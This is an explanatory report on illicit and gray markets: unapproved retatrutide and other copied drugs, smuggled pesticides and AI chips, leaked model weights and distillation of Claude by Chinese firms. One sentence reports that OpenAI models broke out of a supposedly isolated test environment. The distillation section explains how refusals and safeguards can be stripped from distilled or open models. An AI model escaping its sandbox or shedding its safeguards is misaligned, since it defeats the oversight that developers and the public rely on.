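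Sellers offer retatrutide openly. A card on the front counter of a clinic in Lawrenceville, Georgia, lists it beside the approved drugs. In *Black market for unapproved weight-loss drug thrives in Georgia*, Robbins (2026) found more than a dozen medical facilities in the state that sold it. The Lawrenceville clinic's medical director told him that the clinic was doing nothing illegal, which contradicts the FDA's position on compounding. Reporters have also found retatrutide in a Brooklyn convenience store (CBS News, *What a Brooklyn bodega reveals about the craze*) and in South African gyms (Kathrada, 2026, *Illegal weight loss drug floods SA*).

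#### Reported injuries

*The Most Powerful Weight Loss Drug Yet Isn't Approved* (Cara, 2026) describes two reports the FDA received in 2026 of people who died after taking products sold as retatrutide. A 41-year-old woman had a cardiac arrest after using the drug from what the report called an "unreliable source". A 49-year-old patient bought it from an online vendor on a nurse's advice and died after severe dehydration, malnutrition and a cardiac arrest. Australian officials described a patient whose persistent vomiting tore their oesophagus.

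Such reports cannot show that the drug caused the harm. Nobody knows for certain what was in the vials, and people who buy a weight-loss drug may already have heart disease or diabetes. If the vials did contain retatrutide, the users may have taken far more than trial patients did. *Online-Sourced Retatrutide Complicating Impending Diabetic Ketoacidosis* (2026) describes a man with type 1 diabetes who fell dangerously ill after using the drug but also had a bacterial gut infection, which made the causes hard to separate. He knew that retatrutide was unlicensed but had concluded from social media that it was well enough established to use.

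#### Enforcement so far

Lilly has done much of the enforcement itself. By August 2026 it had filed six lawsuits against clinics, pharmacies and other sellers, and had reported thousands of vendors to the authorities. Reed (2026), in *Unapproved obesity drug spawns a black market frenzy*, writes that Lilly's demands to stop selling had little effect. The company relies on state laws and consumer protection and has avoided suing for patent infringement, which could expose its patents to challenge.

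The FDA has sent warning letters, including some to companies that label vials "research use only" but plainly sell them to people who will inject them. Georgia's medical and pharmacy boards know about the trade but had not stopped any sales by October. The head of a trade group for compounding pharmacies told Reed that more enforcement would need more money, which Congress shows no sign of providing.

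Lilly is also pressing card companies to stop processing vendors' payments and social networks to stop carrying their advertisements. This resembles Monsanto's decision to collect royalties at Brazil's grain mills, because thousands of vendors depend on a much smaller number of payment and advertising firms. Pressing these firms could work better than suing clinics, but vendors may be able to switch to other payment methods, while soybean farmers could not easily avoid the mills.

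### How buyers check quality

People who buy drugs outside legal pharmacies have no inspectors and, like buyers of illegal seed, usually nobody to sue. A single buyer also learns too little to judge a seller, because one bad result may be bad luck. Buyers who pool their results can spot a bad seller and warn others, which gives sellers a reason to keep quality up as long as they want repeat business.

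The cat owners built the most elaborate system of this kind. Administrators of the Facebook groups asked for laboratory results before treatment began and recorded each cat's weight, blood counts and signs of liver and kidney trouble in a spreadsheet. At the end of treatment, a volunteer vet often reviewed the blood tests and decided whether the owner could stop. *Owner experience and veterinary involvement with unlicensed GS-441524 treatment* (Negash, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the people who ran this network and found the drugs as citizens without veterinary qualifications.

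The system could detect a vial with no active drug, because a treated cat usually improves quickly. In the 2020 survey, 88 percent of owners reported a noticeable change within a week. Owners would soon have noticed a brand that failed repeatedly.

The spreadsheets were much worse at catching errors that did not stop the drug from working. An injection with 39 percent too much GS-441524 still cures the cat, so the excess did not show up in them. The injections were also very acidic, and around 40 percent of owners reported sores at the injection site. Owners might have thought the sores were an unavoidable side effect of the drug, but acidity also depends on how a maker prepares it.

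Reputation was also fragile. Eighteen percent of owners had used several brands in one course of treatment, mostly because the first brand had become unavailable when they reordered. Facebook removed the original FIP page in August 2020. Some groups both advised owners and helped them obtain the drug, so the people judging the brands had a stake in the trade.

AIDS patients had no comparably quick signal. In February 1992 the FDA warned the buyers' clubs that their capsules of the antiviral ddC might be dangerously strong or weak, as the Los Angeles Times' *Bootleg AIDS Drug Draws FDA Warning* reported. A patient could hardly have noticed this until it had harmed him. The FDA did not intend to close the clubs, and its warning gave their customers a measurement of the dose, which they could not easily get from one another.

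Hepatitis C patients could check their drugs best, with a routine blood test. In the small comparison of generic and branded sofosbuvir, about nine in ten patients in each group had little or no detectable virus after four weeks. A fake would have been obvious within a month, while the patient still had time to change treatment.

Retatrutide buyers can tell from their weight that a vial contains some active drug. To learn more, they look for laboratory certificates, which sellers post to attract customers. The usual test separates the substances in a sample and plots a peak for each. "99 percent pure" means that the drug's peak makes up 99 percent of the total area under the peaks.

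A vial can pass this test and still be dangerous. A vial labeled 10 milligrams may score 99 percent purity whether it holds 6 milligrams or 15, because the test compares the substances in the vial with one another, not with the label. *Retatrutide as a Unimolecular GIP/GLP-1/Glucagon Receptor Tri-Agonist* (2026) adds that the purity figure doesn't measure sterility or endotoxins, which are bacterial fragments that can cause fever and more serious reactions. A buyer also has to trust that the certificate belongs to the batch he receives.

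Independent tests of what is on sale are scarce. *Detection and Excretion Profile of Retatrutide in Human Plasma and Urine* (2026) tested a single sample of material that volunteers had bought for themselves and confirmed that it was retatrutide. In October 2026 CBS News bought products from several sources, sent them to a laboratory, and described the results in its headline as "pretty terrifying" (CBS News' *We bought and tested what was sold*). The older black market in steroids gives some idea of how bad quality can get. *Fake anabolic androgenic steroids on the black market* pools 19 studies and estimates that 36 percent of the steroids were counterfeit and another 37 percent substandard, though results varied enormously between studies.

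Some bad outcomes also go unreported in all of these systems. Owners whose cats died left the groups, and the man with diabetes felt stigmatised when he told doctors what he had taken. Such stigma could discourage others from reporting. The most satisfied customers are therefore likely to dominate the forums where new buyers go for advice.

### What shrinks a market in copied drugs

| Case | Main motive | Quality | Who carried the risk | What shrank the market |
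|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-441524 | No legal drug for a fatal disease | Usually worked, but doses were wrong | Cats, and owners who paid and injected | Legal US supply from June 2024 may have; nobody has measured it |
| AIDS drugs | Few approved treatments | Often unproven; some capsules had dangerous doses | Patients who expected to die without treatment | Better approved drugs |
| Hepatitis C generics | Price of the approved drug | About equal to the branded drugs | Patients, usually with a doctor's prescription | Probably public subsidy |
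| Retatrutide | Stronger effect than legal drugs, and price | Largely unknown | Users, many with legal alternatives | Nothing so far |

The clearest decline came from a better legal product. In 1996 and 1997, many American AIDS patients switched to combinations that included protease inhibitors, a new class of approved drug. *Not Dead Yet* (Onstott, 1997) reports that this drove down sales at the country's dozen or more buyers' clubs, some of them a decade old. The FDA had tolerated the clubs throughout, so a crackdown cannot explain the fall. In the model's terms, the legal alternative (s) had become much more valuable. The clubs survived by offering other services, such as treatment information.

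Subsidies can do the same for a drug that already exists. After Australia added the hepatitis C antivirals to its public scheme in 2016, most patients paid AU$39.50 or less for each prescription. Even a course of three prescriptions cost them less than AU$120, so few Australians would have had a reason to pay FixHepC $1,000.

Approval may do much less to shrink gray and black markets when the legal product is unaffordable. Cara notes that such markets for semaglutide and a similar drug, tirzepatide, appeared soon after regulators approved the drugs, because list prices were high and many insurers would not pay. India's illegal Bt cotton also persisted after approval and declined only once legal seed became cheaper.

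Retatrutide's unofficial market may outlast its approval. Stransky, who founded a company that helps patients obtain medicines, says that cost drives demand for unregulated peptides (the class of molecule these drugs belong to). His business gives him a reason to stress cost, but the history of semaglutide supports him. Lilly wants the FDA to classify retatrutide as a biologic, which would give the drug 12 years without competing copies and bar pharmacies from compounding it even in a shortage. That would protect Lilly's income, but it would also help the company keep the price high enough for illegal sellers to undercut.

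Cheaper legal versions are also becoming harder to get. CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reports that in September 2026 the FDA warned a large compounding pharmacy that it was making copies of approved weight-loss drugs in "inordinate amounts." The FDA has good reason to object, since compounded drugs do not go through its approval process. But some patients who lose that supply will probably turn to vendors whom nobody inspects.

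## Goods that must be smuggled: pesticides and AI chips

Few farmers could make their own pesticides, and no AI company can make an advanced chip without access to one of a handful of factories. Buyers who cannot get these goods lawfully need someone to supply every unit, usually by diverting them from lawful buyers, so investigators can try to count the smuggled units and compare the total with the lawful supply. By contrast, a laboratory can make retatrutide from a published formula, and an Indian farmer can plant seed from a neighbour's harvest.

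### Fake and smuggled pesticides

The most widely used estimate for Europe is that counterfeit pesticides cost lawful manufacturers €1.3 billion a year, or about 14 percent of sales. It comes from *The Economic Cost of IPR Infringement in the Pesticides Sector*, published in 2017 by the European Union's intellectual property office (EUIPO).

EUIPO made its estimate without counting illegal containers. Mondaq's *EUIPO reports on the significant economic effects of counterfeiting* explains the method EUIPO used in a later study of clothing, cosmetics and toys. EUIPO calculates how much lawful producers in each country should have sold, compares this with what they did sell, and attributes part of the gap to counterfeits. Suppose the model predicts lawful sales of €100 million in one country, but manufacturers sell only €80 million. If EUIPO attributes 70 percent of the gap to counterfeits,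 the estimated loss is €14 million.

The result depends on how well the model accounts for other causes of lower sales, such as a mild year for pests or a switch to organic farming. The illegal trade could also be larger than the sales lost to it, because a farmer who buys a cheap fake might have bought nothing at full price. EUIPO's wider figures, €2.8 billion in lost sales and 11,700 lost jobs across the economy, are based on the same uncertain number, so they aren't independent evidence. Still, pesticides seem unusually exposed. The Irish Times' *EU may be losing €60bn in annual sales through IP theft* reports that in 2019 the office put average losses across 11 industries, including pesticides, at 7.4 percent.

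Price gaps drive the trade, because the price of a lawful pesticide has to cover years of safety tests and often a patent, which counterfeiters don't pay for. Traders may declare a shipment as some other chemical, as smugglers of banned refrigerants also do, or route it through a third country to hide its origin. Goods declared as in transit through the EU can also stay there. A counterfeit may contain the right ingredient at the wrong strength, a different pesticide, or nothing useful, and the farmer may not find out until the pests survive.

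Much of the pesticide smuggled from Mexico into the United States is genuine. Federal prosecutors in San Diego have for years charged people with driving small loads of Mexican farm chemicals over the border. Some of the products contain carbofuran, an insecticide so poisonous that American regulators ended its use on food crops in 2009. Police often find it at illegal cannabis plots in California's forests. Others contain amitraz, which beekeepers use against mites. Beekeepers can buy approved amitraz products in the United States, but the Mexican liquid, made for livestock, is cheaper. Lowering the price of the approved products could therefore reduce amitraz smuggling, but it wouldn't affect carbofuran smuggling, because carbofuran has no legal version.

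### What American law forbids

The restrictions on AI chips are newer and have changed almost every year. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A year later it tightened the limits and extended them to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. In April 2025 it also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, had made to comply with the earlier limits. The department lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the H20.

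By December 2026 the United States had barred sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China and was considering sales of the older H200 case by case. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia had stopped selling even the H200s it had licences to sell, though it still earned $2.4 billion from weaker chips in China in its latest quarter.

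The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely places for diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. The rule also formally repeals the January 2025 controls, including the one on model weights.

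Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence if they use such chips to supply Chinese companies with a large amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

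Smuggling these chips into China is a crime, but Chinese law does not forbid selling them once they arrive. The vendors who advertise in Shenzhen are therefore operating legally, which is partly why reporters and researchers can study them.

### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

CNAS (2023) guessed that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand controlled chips would enter China that year, but expected larger operations to follow. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

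The estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. Neither number is known, so a computer repeatedly draws both at random from plausible ranges and records the spread of results. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which reuses the method, gives the ranges as 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips each. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips, and their product is about 118,000 chips, close to the CNAS median.

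Press investigations supplied the evidence for these ranges. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11. Some vendors may have exaggerated their stock or offered the same chips as others. The number of chips per vendor is much less certain than the number of vendors, since the top of its range is almost 60 times the bottom. Many sellers had only dozens of chips, but one described a single order for 2,000.

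Epoch AI, a research institute, also works from the other end of the supply chain, adding up alleged cases of diverted or missing chips. It converts the chips to H100 equivalents, so a chip that computes twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The total is about 282,000, of which Super Micro, an American server maker, accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for 111,000.

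Epoch AI then lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, and raises it because investigators miss many cases. A rough version of the calculation counts three quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the rest, for a total of about 191,000. Cutting that by a fifth for inaccurate reports leaves 153,000. If investigators detect a quarter of all diversion, the true figure is about 610,000. Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000.

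The detection rate is the weakest part of this estimate because nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI based its figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators detect half of all diversion, the estimate falls by half.

Megaspeed is also an uncertain case. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that data centres often leave such equipment in boxes for weeks or months. But according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he also said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look in all the boxes. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating.

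The vendor method gives a higher median of about 700,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI combines the two methods and estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000. Both estimates borrow from the CNAS model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

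Chip counts also miss much of the growth in smuggled computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, about two thirds more than its estimate of 169,000 for 2024. Measured in H100 equivalents, the flow tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000, because smugglers switched to Blackwell chips.

### What share of China's computing power?

Epoch AI reports that the alleged cases equal about a quarter of the computing power China bought lawfully or made at home. This implies a lawful and domestic supply of roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents. The smuggled share of the total is then:

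| Estimate | Smuggled, H100 equivalents | Lawful and domestic | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.2 million | 19% |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.2 million | 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | 1.2 million | 57% |

The real range is wider, because the figures for lawful and domestic supply are estimates too. The table also leaves out foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely.

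A third of China's stock is a large share, but it does not show that the controls failed. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips were about 3 percent of the world's stock, measured in H100 equivalents. China's total, including smuggled chips, was then about 8 percent. Without the controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought many more chips, though nobody knows how many. China's own limits on imports also held the total down.

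Smuggling raised the price of the chips that did arrive. According to Epoch AI, diverted chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At double the price, a laboratory with a fixed budget gets half as many chips. In the model of one buyer and one seller, this markup covers the cost of hiding the trade and the risk of losing a shipment. It may also include extra profit for the few sellers who can obtain chips in large numbers.

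The brief ban on the H20 gives some evidence that legal substitutes reduce smuggling. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion in AI chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, roughly the months when Chinese companies could not buy the H20. Demand in the gray market seemed to fall when the United States lifted the ban, as the model predicts, because buyers regained their best legal option. But Blackwell chips were becoming available in the same months and might have attracted buyers to the gray market even without the ban.

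### The largest prosecutions

| Case | Alleged scale | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees and a broker, United States, March 2026 | $2.5 billion in servers, of which at least $510 million reached China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Technology company owner, California, October 2026 | More than $300 million in servers | Arrested on a three-count indictment |
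| Nvidia manager and eight others, Taiwan, August 2026 | 130 servers, of which 74 reached China | Charged |

*Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) describes the Super Micro indictment. Prosecutors say that servers went to a Southeast Asian company that appeared to be the real buyer, and that brokers then sent many of them on to China. The defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy machines in place of servers that were already gone. One defendant, the Taiwanese broker Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in November 2026, according to *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026). Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

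The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the October arrest. Prosecutors in Taiwan called the Nvidia manager the "central figure" in the scheme. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes the case as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) covers American cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. Its $974 million total is far below the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment, probably because it counts only the $510 million in Super Micro servers that allegedly reached China. In another of the four cases, the official buyer was a Florida property company that had never completed a property deal.

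Courts work slowly compared with the life of a chip. The $510 million in servers allegedly reached China in April and May 2025, but a judge will not sentence Sun until September 2027. By then a buyer would have used the servers for more than two years.

### Why chips leaked more than expected

AI chips should be much easier to control than pesticides. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and a few factories make them. Epoch AI's cases suggest a price of about $25,000 for each H100, and every server has a serial number. Large installations also need support and spare parts, so suppliers have reasons to stay in touch with buyers. Many factories make pesticides and sell them to millions of farmers who never need the maker's help again.

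But a chokepoint in manufacturing gives less control over what happens after the first sale. Huang told senators that the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal no-sale list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers, according to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, suspects that one of these customers was the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Suppliers could sell to the affiliate without a licence because it was in the United States.

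The makers' interests differ too. A counterfeit pesticide takes a sale from the lawful manufacturer, while Nvidia has already been paid for a chip that someone later diverts. Nvidia could face penalties or lose access to government licences, but it has less to gain from finding smugglers than a pesticide company does. One $120 million order, which a broker arranged for a Chinese appliance company, was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

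The high value of AI chips helps smugglers as well as inspectors. A single shipment can earn millions of dollars, enough to justify paying for front companies and false paperwork, which would not be worthwhile for a carload of insecticide. Chip buyers also face less risk of getting a fake, because an engineer can test a chip in minutes by running a program on it, while a farmer may have to wait weeks to judge a pesticide.

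The smuggled share of China's computing power is well above EUIPO's 14 percent for pesticides, though the two figures measure different things. Part of the gap is probably because European farmers can buy an approved pesticide for most pests, while a Chinese laboratory that wants Blackwell chips has no lawful equivalent.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to a forbidden country. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. The department could choose among methods that include periodic inspections and location signals.

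A location signal relies on the speed of light. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

distance in kilometres ≤ 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a computer in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. This location check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it in another device. A chip that never replies may be in China, or it may just be boxed up or disconnected, so someone still has to check in person.

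Nvidia's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, but on November 30 Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install software that can track processors for US government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, though dishonest customers may be able to defeat the software.

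Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill asks for periodic rather than random inspections, which gives buyers time to hide that chips are missing. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case support this objection. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes certifying distributors and tagging shipments that only approved carriers may handle. This would help prevent diversion on the way to the buyer, but would do much less to stop buyers from sending the chips on after delivery.

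None of this was law on December 5, 2026. Two days earlier, the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, along with a ban on Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months and new limits on chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than 50 years, so the requirement will probably take effect. But it would apply only to chips exported or transferred after the Commerce Department imposes it, and would not locate the hundreds of thousands already in China.

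## Copied weights and imitated abilities

Smugglers have to obtain every AI chip they sell, but a thief needs to take a model's weights only once. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Developers often compress each weight to 4 bits, usually with little loss of quality, and at that size the file is small:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 terabytes

A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second moves it in 11,200 seconds, or about three hours.

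Running the model would take at least 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips just to hold the weights, since each chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Each conversation also needs memory, and servers usually contain eight chips, so a realistic minimum is three servers, or about $600,000 of chips at $25,000 each. One server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, would also be enough. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, or about $58 an hour for the server, which a criminal group could afford. A company that wanted to serve millions of customers would need thousands of chips, so a chip shortage restrains large users of stolen weights much more than small ones.

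Seed is also cheap to multiply, but each new batch of Gujarat's hybrids took a season, land and many skilled workers. However, cotton farmers already owned fields to plant it in, while few people own a server that can run a model of this size.

### Leaks so far

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights to researchers and officials who applied for them. Someone leaked the weights to the public on March 3. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports that Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down. On July 18, however, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, much as Brazil legalised soybeans that farmers had already planted. The leak may have influenced Meta's decision, although Meta was already more open than its rivals because it had been giving weights to outside researchers.

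In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Both leaks came through people or organisations to whom the developer had given the weights, so no break-in was needed. Neither model was the best in the world at the time.

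As of December 5, 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. In the closest known case, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Those secrets concerned Google's chips and the software that links them, not model weights.

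The lack of reported thefts is only moderately reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and a state that had stolen weights would have good reason to use them quietly. A company that noticed a theft might choose not to announce it. But if a thief sold or published the weights, that would be hard to miss, so we can be fairly confident that no leading closed model has reached the public through theft.

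### Security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
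| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The best state hackers on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND thought that any company would need about five years and help from national security agencies to reach the fifth level.

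Developers publish little about their security, so outsiders cannot place them on this scale with much confidence. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers without a state's resources. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target the company specifically, so it was aiming for roughly the third level, but without protection against some insiders. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated weight security that July as needing "significant effort" before it could be implemented. No leading developer has since shown publicly that it could keep out a determined state.

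One of Anthropic's protections is a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights, which relies on the weights being a large file. Copying 1.4 terabytes would take 13 days at 10 megabits per second, compared with about three hours at 1 gigabit per second, so security staff would have more time to notice. Tighter limits are difficult because a provider also has to send answers to its customers, though text takes up little bandwidth.

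AI may be making RAND's budgets out of date. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 British government finding that one full attempt by a public model at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65. The models completed only a little more than half of the steps, but that was six times as many as models from 18 months earlier. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached Hugging Face's systems. This suggests that a leading developer can be wrong about which of its computers are isolated, although the incident was not a theft of weights.

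### Encryption, 1991 to 2000

Encryption software is the nearest precedent for an export restriction on information. Until late 1996, the United States kept it on the same list as tanks and missiles. Companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software only if its keys were at most 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, which is few enough for an attacker to try them all. In 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days with about 120 computers. The version for Americans used 128-bit keys, and no computer can feasibly try every key of that length.

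Strong encryption spread despite export restrictions, by routes that also matter for AI. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and people abroad were soon using copies of it. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. The export rules exempted printed books, so PGP's supporters also published the program's code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned a later edition and rebuilt the software.

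Finally, foreigners wrote their own encryption software. The mathematics was public, and a competent programmer could implement it in weeks. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

In January 2000 the US government let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single review. Online shopping needed strong encryption, Congress was considering bills to loosen the export rules, and American software companies had complained for years that the rules were costing them sales to foreign rivals. In May 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges had also held that the rules violated the free speech rights of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, although the court later agreed to rehear the case.

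The controls did have an effect before then. Most people use whatever their browser contains, and for years the standard browsers outside North America contained weak encryption. Anyone who wanted stronger encryption could find it, so the controls mainly affected people who did not look for it. The controls also continued to weaken security after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

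In one respect, a leading model's weights are easier for the government to control than encryption. A programmer could rewrite an encryption program from a published paper, but nobody can recreate 2.8 trillion weights without an expensive training run. The encryption precedent applies better to training methods, which researchers can publish, remember and take to a new employer. It also fits distillation fairly well, because a distiller does not need the original file either.

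### How distillation works

The term originally had a narrow technical meaning. In the version that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, developers train one model (the student) to match the probabilities that another (the teacher) gives to each possible next word, by making this sum as small as possible:

loss = −Σ T(w) × log S(w)

T(w) is the probability the teacher gives word w, S(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all words. Suppose the teacher continues "The water was" with "cold" 70 percent of the time, "cool" 20 percent and "icy" 10 percent. A student trained on these numbers learns about all three words from one example.

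Customers of a hosted model usually see only the text it produces. If it answers "cold", they would have to ask many times to discover the other words it might have chosen. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore describes today's distillation as training on synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote. This is less efficient per example than training on the full range of likely words, but it works well. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it also trained a much smaller model on R1's worked solutions. The small model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, and R1 solved 79.8 percent. A model of the same size that learned by trial and error, without R1's solutions, solved 47 percent.

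Some campaigns collect grades and reasoning as well as answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade other answers against a list of criteria so that it could use the grades to guide its own model's training. It also gave Claude finished answers and asked for the reasoning that might have led to them. Reasoning is especially useful for training a student model because it contains the steps as well as the result.

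A distilled model does not get the teacher's weights or design. It learns only from the teacher's outputs, and it learns most about the subjects its developer asked the teacher about. If the teacher refuses to build a tool for breaking into computers, the developer gets no examples of one to train on. The developer can also leave the refusals out of the training data, so the distilled model need not learn to refuse. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. This is plausible, but open models can lose their safeguards too, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

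### The campaigns

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies bought access from resellers, and one reseller network ran over 20,000 accounts at once. In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators with a larger accusation, this time against Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*.

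| Company | Exchanges with Claude, as alleged | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million, from about 25,000 accounts | – |

Besides the volume of requests, Anthropic says that details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check most of this, and Anthropic competes with all four companies and campaigns for tighter export controls. But the American government has since made similar accusations, which it says are based on its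 own information.

The numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what the companies did with the answers. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (pieces of text), which is only a guess, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens. That would be well under 1 percent of the more than ten trillion tokens developers use to train large models, but a great deal for the later stages of training. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to train the small models that learned from R1. Compared with that, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek look modest, while MiniMax's 13 million look like a major part of a plan to train a model.

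#### Official statements

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, signed a memo accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with AI companies, help them develop defences and "explore" ways to hold the distillers accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that a House committee had approved a bill the previous day that would create a public list of distillers and allow sanctions against them. It adds that American AI companies had shared little information about the campaigns because they were unsure whether antitrust law allowed it.

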